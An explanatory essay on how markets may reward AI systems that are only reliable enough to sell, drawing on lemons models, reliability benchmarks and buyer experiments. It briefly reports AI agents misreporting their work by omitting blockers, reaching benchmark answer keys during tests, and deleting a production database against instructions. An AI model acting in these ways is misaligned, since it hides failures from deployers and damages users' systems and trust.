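# Market pressure to deploy AI systems that are reliable only enough to sell

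## The argument, and what buyers of AI systems can check

Companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems much as they sell other software, by subscription, by volume of use, or as part of a larger product. A hospital may buy a system to draft clinical notes, an airline may buy one to answer customers, and a software firm may buy one to write and edit code. The provider is the company that builds or sells the system. The deployer is the organisation that buys it and uses it on its own customers, patients or staff. Many recent systems are agents, which receive a goal and work through a series of steps using tools such as a web browser or a booking database. Often nobody watches each step.

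Capability is what an AI system can do at its best. Reliability is how consistently it does its task across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how bounded and predictable its failures are. A very capable system can still be unreliable. For example, it may process a complicated refund correctly and get the same refund wrong an hour later. Providers usually know more than deployers about how often this happens. For half a century, economists have studied markets where sellers know more than buyers. One of their worries, which also applies to AI, is that competition may reward products that look good enough to sell but that sellers have tested too little.

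### Four premises

The argument behind the worry has four premises.

1. Reliability costs money and time.
2. Buyers cannot see it when they decide what to buy and what to pay.
3. Sales depend on what buyers do see, such as price, speed, features and scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
4. Nobody else, whether a court, an insurer or a regulator, makes the seller pay for failures.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows. A provider that spends three months making failures rarer gives up three months of work on the things that sell, and gains nothing in the market for it. Competitors that skip the reliability work gain an advantage, so even an honest provider that would prefer to be careful has a reason to stop doing it.

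Different economic ideas are relevant to each premise of the argument. Whether reliability is costly depends partly on whether a provider can release a system early and repair it cheaply later. It also depends on quality shading, in which a seller deliberately saves money on quality that buyers cannot see. Auditors look for this by checking whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model. The premise that buyers cannot see reliability is the starting point of the lemons problem, in which buyers pay only for average quality and good sellers leave. Experimenters have tested this prediction on AI systems. Certification and disclosure are attempts to let buyers see reliability. Reputation is relevant to the premise about sales, because buyers who remember failures buy less later, and any shift of competition towards reliability would count against the argument. Low-end disruption is a rival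 explanation, in which buyers know that the product is worse and choose it because it is cheap. Liability is relevant to the premise that nobody else makes the seller pay.

### The argument applied to AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made this case for AI at length in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. All three listed OpenAI, an AI provider, as their affiliation. Their subject, "responsible development", is wider than reliability and includes misuse and effects on society, but the paper contains every part of the argument. Careful development requires data collection, testing and research, delays release, and sometimes reduces performance, as when a maker caps the speed of a self-driving car. Buyers cannot directly evaluate the safety of aviation software, and they will have the same trouble with complex machine learning models. If they cannot assess the risk,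 they cannot adjust what they pay to account for it. They could wait and count the failures after release, but they would have to live through those failures first.

Askell and colleagues added a race to this argument. Suppose each company values first place above second and second above third. One company cuts its testing to move faster, which lowers the expected rank of the others and gives them a reason to cut too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as if they had all been careful, but with riskier products. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) called this a collective action problem, in which each company acts in its own interest and all of them end up worse off.

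The paper acknowledges that the race requires at least a moderate advantage to being first, and that late entrants often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research and the market's response. It also calls treating companies as pure profit-seekers a worst case. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early but do not race to the bottom on safety. The paper attributes this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. If that is right, the argument depends heavily on its premise about outside penalties, and nothing about AI as a technology makes the race inevitable.

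According to the paper, a company may not know how risky its own product is, because neural networks are hard to interpret. If the company is overconfident, it will test too little in good faith, and a rule that forces it to publish what it knows will not help much.

### What buyers can know, and when

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before purchase and an experience good only after use, but they can't reliably judge a credence good even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence" in 1973. Repair work is the usual example, because a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

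A single AI product can have all three kinds of quality. Its price and speed are search qualities. A firm finds out within a week or so of use whether the product's drafts suit the house style. The firm may never find out whether a legal memo the product wrote missed a relevant case.

The premise that buyers cannot see reliability has a weaker and a stronger reading, and whether reputation can keep sellers in check depends on which is right. If reliability is an experience quality, buyers discover that a system is unreliable by using it and then switch to another seller, so reputation can work. If it is a credence quality, buyers cannot tell that the system was unreliable even after using it.

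Hidden quality is any part of a product's quality that the buyer cannot observe when deciding whether to buy. It also differs from an externality, which is a harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller. Askell and colleagues give the example of algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The errors hurt the accused more than they hurt the court system that bought the tool, so a court with perfect information might still buy it.

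A simple calculation distinguishes hidden quality from an externality. Suppose one more round of testing costs the provider *c*, is worth *b* to buyers and spares outsiders harm worth *h*. The round is worth doing if *b* + *h* > *c*. The provider, however, considers only the share *s* of the buyers' gain that it recovers through price and repeat custom, and the share *l* of the outsiders' gain that it recovers through liability and regulation, so it does the testing if *sb* + *lh* > *c*. If *c* = 6, *b* = 10 and *h* = 2, testing is worthwhile, but with *s* = 0.3 and *l* = 0.5 the provider gets back only 3 + 1 = 4 and skips it. Hidden quality corresponds to a low *s* and an externality to a low *l*. Better information for buyers raises *s* but may not change *l*.

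### How researchers measure reliability

How low *s* is likely to be for AI depends on what anyone can measure. The most thorough attempt to measure reliability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a group at Princeton University (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It takes its categories from aviation, nuclear power and car safety, and splits reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics in total.

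Consistency measures whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Its central metric, outcome consistency, is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs on a task that succeed. With five runs, five successes or five failures give a score of 1, a four-to-one split gives 0.36, and a three-to-two split gives 0.04. Consistency also covers how much the sequence of actions and the cost vary between runs.

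Robustness is accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers created disturbances by making tools fail, changing data formats and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning.

Predictability measures how well users can judge from an agent's stated confidence whether it got a task right. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how sure it was, on a scale from 0 to 100, and scored the squared difference between that figure and the outcome. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident on the tasks it got right than on those it got wrong.

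Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the breach. The overall reliability score averages the other three dimensions and leaves safety out, because an average would obscure a rare disaster among many harmless runs.

The team ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The 165 GAIA questions require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and rebookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times under identical conditions, in five paraphrases, and in a version where tools failed with a probability of 20%.

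### What the measurements show

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that AI agents became only slightly more reliable over two years in which their accuracy rose quickly. The scores are public on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

The pattern is easier to see in three of the site's pages for single models, Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last row comes from the university's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and its *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

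| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.79 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on the airline tasks rose by 19 points and outcome consistency rose by 0.03. The GAIA consistency score of 0.60 is more worrying. By the formula, that score over five runs means that the runs did not all end the same way on between 42% and 63% of the questions.

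Claude 3 Haiku is nearly as consistent as GPT-5.2 because it fails at the same tasks each time. Engineers value consistency, but this also explains part of the headline finding that reliability gains are small. An old model that gets most things wrong every time starts with a high consistency score and has little room to improve. Robustness scores are also near their ceiling for most models. Whether the gains look small also depends on the scale. From the lowest agent on the tracker to the highest, the shortfall from perfect reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.13, less than half its original size. The shortfall in accuracy between the same two agents drops from about 83% to 25%, which is a bigger improvement, but not vastly bigger.

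The findings on predictability do not depend on that choice of scale, and they matter more directly to buyers. Newer models are better at estimating how often they are right overall, but on τ-bench, most models' confidence scores were no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. On GAIA, the ability to tell them apart has stagnated or got worse in some of the latest models. A deployer who wants to send only the doubtful cases to a human therefore cannot rely on the agent to identify them.

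In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, three of the researchers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, explain how they might be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Very high accuracy might make reliability moot, although they think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes autonomous work. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but its progress may still be fast. A straight line through their data would reach 100% reliability in three years, though they expect each further tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before.

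The tracker also lags behind model releases. In late November 2026 its newest entries were still GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2. The newer models may be much more consistent, but buyers could not get an independent reliability score for them from the tracker. That delay is evidence that buyers cannot see reliability when they choose a model.

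Even the specialists had problems that few purchasing departments would have found. In the preprint, the formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs did not all agree, until four outside readers spotted the mistake. The Princeton University team also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers during the test. In one case the answer was in a file next to the question, and in others the agent went to a website that hosted the answer key. The team has fixed both problems.

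### How many trials a buyer needs

If an agent succeeds on 90% of its runs and its failures are independent of one another, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of handling eight cases in a row without a failure and a 99.999999% chance of getting at least one of the eight right. A service desk needs the agent to handle every case correctly, but a demonstration that allows a second try comes close to measuring only the chance of at least one success.

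Another agent could also score 90% by always succeeding on nine tenths of the tasks and always failing on the rest. On a task picked at random, it has a 90% chance of eight successes in a row. Its outcome consistency is 1.0, against 0.64 for the agent that fails at random. A test that runs each task once gives both agents the same score, but a buyer can avoid the second agent's failures by not giving it the tasks it cannot do.

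Errors also compound when AI tools are linked in sequence. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, describes work by Kwansub Yun and Claire Hast on a chain of three medical AI tools with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 97%. Their combined accuracy was 74%, the product of the three. A clinic that checked each tool's data sheet would have seen no accuracy below 85%.

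Buyers need many trials to check for rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a buyer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, because 0.999ⁿ first drops below 0.05 at *n* = 2,995. (Dividing three by the failure rate gives a close estimate.) If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,700. Checking 3,000 results at five minutes each takes a person 250 hours, and the buyer may have to start again after an update to the model. Showing the 99.999% reliability that the Princeton researchers mention for the most demanding uses would take some 300,000 trials without a failure.

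Comparing two sellers takes even more trials. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a system that fails once in 1,000 trials from one that fails twice, at the usual 5% significance level, a buyer needs around 23,500 trials of each. By the same arithmetic, a perfect score on all 130 standard τ-bench runs would rule out only failure rates above 2.3%. Even that overstates the evidence, because five runs of one task tell a buyer less than one run of each of five independent tasks.

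### Whether use teaches buyers anything

A buyer might skip testing an AI system and judge its reliability through use, but this works only if users can recognise a bad answer. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, tested whether people can. They gave 1,263 online participants an estimation task with advice from an algorithm whose quality the participants could not verify.

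The researchers then tried two remedies. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped participants recognise its bias but made their decisions considerably worse. Showing them the correct answer after every round improved their decisions. In economic terms, only the feedback turned a credence quality into an experience quality. Biermann and colleagues used an artificial task and participants with no professional stake in it, so a radiologist or an accountant might do better. But many uses of AI lack prompt feedback, because someone who already had the right answer would seldom need the advice.

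Agents are also hard to check because the user often sees only a report of the work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) disclosed that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, calls the problem "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, and on most other alignment tests the new models did about as well as their predecessor. But a report that leaves out the missing file looks just like a report on finished work, so the deployer can discover the omission only by redoing some of the work. OpenAI's disclosure also shows that a seller will sometimes reveal such failures without being asked.

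### The scores that buyers do see

Most buyers will look at published benchmark scores instead of running any of these tests. Those scores usually give one accuracy figure from one run, which doesn't measure reliability. They can also overstate how well a system usually performs. GAIA's public leaderboard, by its own description, shows only the best run of each system, although the benchmark's paper gives averages over several runs when possible.

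We can estimate how much that rule could raise a score. If an agent had GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on GAIA and were tested on 165 questions, its accuracy would vary by about 2.5 percentage points between runs by chance alone. Its best of five runs would be about 3 points above its true average, and its best of twenty about 5. That is enough to reverse the order of two systems a couple of points apart. Less consistent agents gain more from the rule, so the leaderboard rewards inconsistency, which deployers would want to avoid. The rule lets providers select among runs, but it doesn't show how many runs are behind any given entry or prove that providers make heavy use of selection.

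A product can also score differently from the model it is built on. Princeton University's *HAL*, a broader leaderboard for agents from the same group, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored much better on one benchmark when the researchers changed the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Deployers usually buy the model and software together, in a combination that no public benchmark has tested.

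### Pilots and cheap checks

The best reply to this argument is that serious buyers run pilots on their own cases, compare suppliers and write conditions into the contract instead of relying on leaderboards. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that a deployer could set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves the pilot. They also point out that AI coding assistants have spread widely despite imperfect reliability, because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect.

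This reply is right about a large part of the market. A bank that handles 50,000 customer queries a week can collect 3,000 checked cases in a few days. Software firms can run generated code against automatic tests as often as they like, at almost no cost, and reject whatever fails. For these buyers, reliability is close to a search quality, and the claim that they cannot see it is false.

Testing helps other buyers much less. A pilot of 500 cases without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 0.6%. Pilots run on typical cases with attentive staff, while the damage tends to come from unusual cases after staff have stopped watching closely. The results mostly stay inside the firm that paid for them, so a small clinic usually learns nothing from a large hospital's pilot. Automatic tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for.

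Rabanser and colleagues cite three failures that came to light after the systems were deployed. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They argue that their metrics could have given warning of all three. That is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the failures afterwards and did not test those systems before release.

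### AI uses in order of checkability

How well the premise holds therefore varies with the use. It depends on how much one check costs, how soon the right answer is known, and whether failures are common enough to count. The rows below are ordered from easiest to hardest to check. This order is a judgement based on those three factors, not a measurement, and neighbouring rows could change places.

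| Use | What reveals a failure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Code with thorough tests; proofs in a proof-checking language | A program checks the output | In seconds or minutes, before use |
| Copying figures from invoices or forms | A person compares a sample with the originals | In minutes, before use |
| Short-range forecasts, such as next week's sales | The true figure arrives | In days or weeks |
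| Refunds, bookings and other customer service | Accounts that do not balance, and complaints from those who notice | In weeks, and only in part |
| Research summaries and reports | Someone repeats part of the work | After hours of effort; omissions leave no trace |
| Legal, medical or financial advice to lay people | A second expert, or a bad outcome with several possible causes | After months or years, if ever |
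| Unattended control of machinery, or alarms for rare dangers | Thousands of trials, or an accident | Often too late |
| Scores that decide who gets bail, a loan or a job | For the people refused, nothing: nobody sees how they would have done | Never, for that group |

The deployer's choices can move a use up or down this table. A coding agent belongs in the top row if a programmer reads and tests its code, but near the bottom, with the unattended machinery, if it has permission to change a live database unsupervised.

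## When good sellers are driven out

Buyers who cannot tell good AI systems from bad ones can still estimate their average quality, and they will pay a price based on that average. This hurts a seller whose system is much better than average. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) worked out how far the damage can go, using second-hand cars as the example ("lemon" is American slang for a car that turns out to be defective). He chose cars because they are easy to picture and did not claim the example was realistic.

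### How the market unravels

Suppose the quality of the cars in a town is spread evenly from 0 (worthless) to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If everyone could see quality, and buyers had enough money, every car would be sold.

Now suppose that only the owners can see quality. Buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at a single price, *p*.

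1. An owner sells only if the car's quality is *p* or less.
2. The cars on offer therefore run evenly from 0 to *p*, and their average quality is *p*/2.
3. Buyers value a car of that quality at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*.
4. Since 0.75*p* is always less than *p*, nobody buys at any price. (Prices above 2 do no better, because average quality cannot rise above 1.)

The market might collapse in stages. Buyers first assume that every car is for sale, so they expect an average quality of 1 and offer 1.5. Owners of cars better than 1.5 then withdraw, the average drops to 0.75, and buyers cut their offer to 1.125. More owners withdraw, and the next offer is about 0.84. Each round cuts the offer by a quarter. After ten rounds it is below 0.09 and 96% of the cars have left the market, the best ones first. An average car is worth half a unit more to a buyer than to its owner, so the town loses that much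 value per car, even though nobody has bought a bad one.

Economists call this process adverse selection. It can also happen when buyers know more than sellers. Akerlof used it to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. Applicants knew more about their health than the insurer did, so each rise in the premium discouraged the healthiest from buying. In a 1956 survey, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. Retirement probably explains part of the drop, since most people with medical insurance had it through group policies, often at work.

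### Which assumptions matter

The collapse depends on six assumptions. Relaxing any of them except the fifth weakens it.

- Sellers know the quality of each item and buyers do not. If neither side knows, good sellers have no reason to leave. Akerlof noted that trade then goes ahead much as it does under full information, at a price based on expected quality.
- Buyers value the goods only a little more than sellers do. If buyers value a car at *k* times its quality, they will pay *kp*/2, so the market collapses only when *k* is below 2. At *k* = 2.5 every owner could sell at a price of 2.
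- The worst goods are worthless. If the law kept cars of quality below 0.5 off the road, a price of 1.5 would work, because the cars on offer would average 1. Two thirds of the remaining cars would sell. With the minimum at 0.67, a third of the quality of the best car, all of them would.
- Buyers know the average quality and lower their offers as soon as it drops. Buyers who are slow to notice keep the price up and some of the good sellers in.
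- Sellers cannot change the quality of what they own. A manufacturer can, and may use that freedom to cut quality instead of leaving.
- Good sellers have no way to stand out. Inspections, guarantees, voluntary disclosure and a trusted name that commands a higher price are all ways out of the average.

In a simpler version of Akerlof's model, with only two levels of quality, good sellers withdraw only if they value their product at more than the average product is worth to buyers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) used this version in its background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof shared that year.

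Suppose a good AI tool is worth $100,000 a year to a clinic and a bad one $20,000. If a share λ of the tools is bad, a clinic that cannot tell them apart will pay at most $100,000 − $80,000λ. A vendor that needs $70,000 per clinic to install and support a good tool leaves the market once λ passes 37.5%, while one that needs only $30,000 stays until λ passes 87.5%. Whether good sellers stay therefore depends as much on what they must earn from each additional customer as on how many bad sellers there are.

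### An experiment with AI lemons

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people behave as buyers in such a market. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 yes-or-no decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, participants could answer themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, which the researchers converted into a small cash bonus, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Participants learned the result of each decision immediately.

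Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The pool of ten contained three, six or nine lemons, depending on the group, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. A seventh group, with nine lemons, saw the accuracy label and the quality of the data behind each system, which was enough to identify every lemon. This full-disclosure group had 30 members, and the other six had 50 each. The researchers refreshed the pool after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

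To predict what a rational participant would do, Erlei and colleagues assumed from earlier studies that people working alone would be right 55% of the time. That accuracy earns them an average of 16.5 coins per decision, which they give up when they delegate. A good system earns 27 coins on average and a lemon 4.5. With three lemons and no label, the expected gain from delegating is 0.7 × 27 + 0.3 × 4.5 − 16.5 = 3.75 coins.

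The label changes the odds of picking a good system according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A low label always means a lemon, so a sensible participant avoids those systems. In the pool with three lemons, that leaves seven good systems and one lemon, so the chance of picking a good one rises from 70% to 87.5%.

| Lemons in ten | What participants saw | Best chance of picking a good system | Expected gain per delegated decision, in coins | Should they delegate? |
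|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Names only | 70% | +3.75 | Yes |
| 3 | Accuracy label | 87.5% | +7.69 | Yes |
| 6 | Names only | 40% | −3.00 | No |
| 6 | Accuracy label | 67% | +3.00 | Yes |
| 9 | Names only | 10% | −9.75 | No |
| 9 | Accuracy label | 25% | −6.38 | No |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | 100% | +10.50 | Yes |

These gains follow from the stated accuracies. The paper's figures for three and nine lemons differ from them by up to 1.5 coins but have the same signs. Without a label, delegating produces a gain only when fewer than about 47% of the systems are lemons. The label raises that limit to about 72%.

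### How the participants behaved

Participants delegated less to AI when the pool held more lemons, but they adjusted much less than they should have, underusing AI when lemons were rare and overusing it when they were common. They delegated about 60% of decisions with three lemons in the pool, 48% with six and 33% with nine. These figures combine the groups with and without the accuracy label, whose delegation rates did not differ significantly. Participants also overestimated the number of lemons in the pool with three and underestimated it in the other two, and thirty rounds of feedback hardly improved their estimates.

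The label helped people choose better systems, although it did not make them delegate more. Participants with the label earned 36 more coins per ten decisions when there were three lemons and 24 more when there were six, or roughly one more correct answer in each case. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins and was not statistically significant. Erlei and colleagues' regression suggests that the label offset about two thirds of the loss from doubling the lemons, although they say it was strong enough to offset the doubling. Without a label, participants earned 39 fewer coins per ten decisions with six lemons than with three. Those who had the label and six lemons still earned 14 fewer than those with three lemons and no label.

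With full information, people could identify the one good system every time, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than if they had always delegated, a loss of nearly a fifth. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as explanations, but did not test them. Even so, this group earned 91 more coins per ten decisions than the unlabelled group facing the same nine lemons.

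The experiment tests only the buyers' half of Akerlof's model. The researchers fixed the price and kept ten systems on offer in every round, so no good seller could leave. The results suggest that if sellers could leave, overly cautious buyers might needlessly reduce sales of good systems in a market with few lemons. In a market full of lemons, buyers who cut back too little might slow the collapse, but most of their money would go to the lemons.

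The lemons were also unrealistically bad. A system that is right on 15% of yes-or-no questions is worse than a coin toss, and anyone who noticed could reverse its answers and be right 85% of the time. Differences that matter in practice, such as one failure in 1,000 versus two, are far harder to notice, so real buyers might learn even less from experience. But a company choosing a supplier for several years has more reason to investigate than someone earning a few pence per answer.

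### Fertiliser and seed in Uganda

Economists have looked for evidence on sellers in markets outside AI. For *Lemon Technologies and Adoption* (2017), Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues sent undercover shoppers to 129 shops in Uganda to buy 369 samples of urea, a nitrogen fertiliser. Genuine urea is 46% nitrogen. In laboratory tests, the samples averaged 31.8%, which is 31% less than it should be, and none reached the full amount. The shoppers also bought 30 samples of hybrid maize seed, which on trial plots yielded about as much as a half-and-half mixture of genuine hybrid seed and the traditional seed that farmers already had.

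Good and bad fertiliser sold for about the same price, as the lemons model predicts. Bold and colleagues calculated that farmers who bought both products in the shops would earn an average return of 6.5%, well below local interest rates of 20% to 25%. With genuine products they would have earned 83.6%. Yet the market had not vanished, since between 10% and 13% of the farmers surveyed used urea in a given season.

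The paper's explanation is that farmers learn about quality only slowly. Harvests also depend on soil, seed and weather, so one poor harvest is weak evidence against the fertiliser. In a model based on the trial plots, farmers had strong evidence after a single season if more than 55% of the nitrogen was missing, but at average shop quality they needed more than ten seasons. That would explain why only 4% of the samples were missing more than half of their nitrogen, and why selling good fertiliser brought little reward. After one season with genuine urea, only about one farmer in five would pay more than the going price for it, and after five seasons about 70% would. An honest new seller could succeed, but only with enough money to wait for farmers to recognise the quality.

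This is a more useful comparison for AI than a total collapse. It suggests that bad products survive when their faults are small enough for users to blame on something else.

The central measurement, from Uganda, may be wrong. In *Non-Labor Input Quality and Small Farms in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a review for the World Bank, Michelson, Gourlay and Wollburg (2022) found that nitrogen shortages in urea are "exceedingly rare", which makes the Ugandan result an outlier. They suggest laboratory error as a possible explanation. When another team sent urea samples to a Ugandan laboratory and an American one, the Ugandan laboratory reported between 20% and 70% nitrogen, although even pure urea cannot contain 70%. The American laboratory found about 46% in nearly every sample. Sellers would also gain little from diluting urea, because it is cheap and buyers can see sand in it.

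Bold and colleagues' laboratory did measure 46% nitrogen in urea that they had bought in bulk from a wholesaler. This counts in the laboratory's favour, but not enough to outweigh the other studies. If the readings were too low, so was the estimated return of 6.5%.

The seed result is also in doubt, though it does not depend on the nitrogen tests. Barriga and Fiala (2020), in *The Supply Chain for Seed in Uganda*, found generally good seed and no evidence of serious faking. The variation they did find looked more like the result of poor storage and handling. If seed spoils in a damp storeroom, the shopkeeper may know no more about its quality than the farmer does. The market would then have a quality problem without the adverse selection that the lemons model describes.

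Whatever the fertiliser contained, the farmers whom Bold and colleagues surveyed expected 38% of the nitrogen to be missing. In a randomised trial in Tanzania, Michelson, Magomba and Maertens (*Restoring Trust*, 2024) told farmers and sellers in some markets that the local urea had tested well, and purchases rose. Buyers can therefore shrink a market by wrongly believing it is full of lemons, even if almost every seller is good.

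### How well the model fits the large AI providers

The lemons model is a poor fit for the companies that sell the most widely used general AI models. A car owner has little control over the car's quality, while these companies decide how much to spend on reliability. And once a provider has built a reliable model, it has little reason to withdraw it. It has already spent most of the development money, and serving one more customer costs comparatively little, so it resembles the vendor in the clinic example that stays in the market until seven eighths of the tools are bad. If low prices do harm, they are more likely to do it when the provider plans its next model and decides how much testing to pay for.

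A seller's incentive to improve quality also depends on how many sellers there are. Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge a product by the average of its group, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group rather than to the seller who provided it. Each seller gets about 1/300 of the benefit from improving its own product in a market with 300 equal sellers, but about a third in a market with three. Business customers can also tell the large AI providers apart by name, so they do not have to judge them all by one average.

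The strongest AI systems sell at a premium, whereas the model predicts one common price. That premium could be entirely for capability, which buyers can mostly see for themselves. It would be further evidence against the model only if a more reliable system sold for more than an equally capable but less reliable one, which would show that the market rewards reliability. To knowingly pay more for reliability, buyers would need reliability scores that most of them do not have.

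It is also unclear whether providers know enough about their own systems for adverse selection to work. Askell and colleagues argued that a company may misjudge the risks of its own neural networks. If it can't tell whether its system is better or worse than average, it can't decide whether to leave the market on that basis. The provider usually still knows more than the customer, but the gap is smaller than between a car's owner and a buyer.

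The effect of general distrust does carry over to AI. A hospital that had a bad experience with one company's chatbot may turn down another company's reliable one because it has no easy way to learn that the second is better. The good provider stays in business but loses the sale, much like the Tanzanian shopkeepers who sold good urea.

### Small vendors of specialised tools

The model fits better where many little-known vendors sell to buyers who rarely share their experiences, as with tools that predict which patients will need hospital care or which police officers need early intervention. There may be no well-known benchmark for the task. Each customer may also need installation, training and support, so a good vendor cannot survive for long if it can charge only the price of an average product.

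In 2023, Wheeler argued in *Machine learning models and the market for lemons* that the market for machine learning models is highly susceptible to good sellers being driven out. Wheeler, a consultant who sells predictive models, had seen a competitor advertise the "most accurate" models of population health. A model's accuracy depends on the population, so no vendor could support such a general claim, but most health systems had no way to check it. Wheeler feared that sellers of poor models could always undercut sellers of good ones.

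The prices that Wheeler reports do not match that fear, however. One was $900,000 for a police early-intervention system that nobody had evaluated, and Wheeler was still in business and could easily undercut a six-figure price. In a lemons market, wary buyers pay little because they expect to be disappointed. A police force that pays $900,000 for an untested system is not wary enough. Buyers like that don't drive good vendors out through low prices, but they also give vendors no reason to test. The post is one seller's impression, with no data on which vendors have left or how good they were, so it doesn't show how common either kind of buyer is.

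Wheeler advises buyers to test the product on their own records. A health system can give the vendor its data for 2019, ask for a forecast of 2020, and compare the forecast with what happened. This takes little work because the answers are already on file, and it lets a good vendor with no reputation prove itself before the sale. It works less well for tools that write clinical notes or legal memos, because the files seldom contain a single right answer.

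## When sellers cut the quality buyers cannot see

A large AI provider rarely has to decide whether to leave the market, but it constantly decides how much to spend on quality. In quality shading, a seller deliberately spends less on quality that buyers cannot see while maintaining the visible features. For example, the maker of a customer-service agent could run half as many test conversations before each update, or have the agent check each refund once instead of twice. The agent would sound as fluent as before and might answer faster.

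In quality shading, sellers stay in the market and make their products worse, whereas adverse selection drives good sellers out. Shading can continue even in a growing market with famous brands and high prices.

Suppose a provider charges $10 for 1,000 requests that cost it $6 to answer, and $1 of that cost pays for a second check of each answer. Dropping the check raises its profit from $4 to $5. If customers cannot tell, the price and the number of sales stay the same, so the provider gains even if the check was worth $3 to customers. A provider that cares only about profit will keep making such cuts until buyers notice or someone penalizes it.

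A company that tests too little because it overestimates its product is not shading, since it does not mean to save on quality. A company that openly sells a weaker model at a lower price is not shading either.

### Rewards for work that can be measured

Sellers can begin cutting hidden quality without anyone deciding to make a product worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the example of a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills that were tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

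The critics' case is based on a model in which a worker divides time between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot. Pay is a fixed sum plus a reward, α, for each unit of measured output. If both tasks are equally tiring per hour, a worker offered any α above zero will spend all their time on the measured task, because time spent on the other earns no reward. If α is zero, the worker has no preference between the tasks and will divide the hours as the employer wishes. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

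Holmstrom and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A homeowner can measure the finishing date but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract pays a fixed sum. Commercial construction contracts often do reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to more standardised work, whose quality the buyer can specify and monitor.

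Tasks do not always compete so directly. If the employer can measure one task without error and the other not at all, the best reward for the measured task is

α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more measured work and *B*₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which extra measured work raises the cost of doing more unmeasured work, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly unmeasured work becomes more costly as the worker does more of it. (The formula applies when the worker does some of both.)

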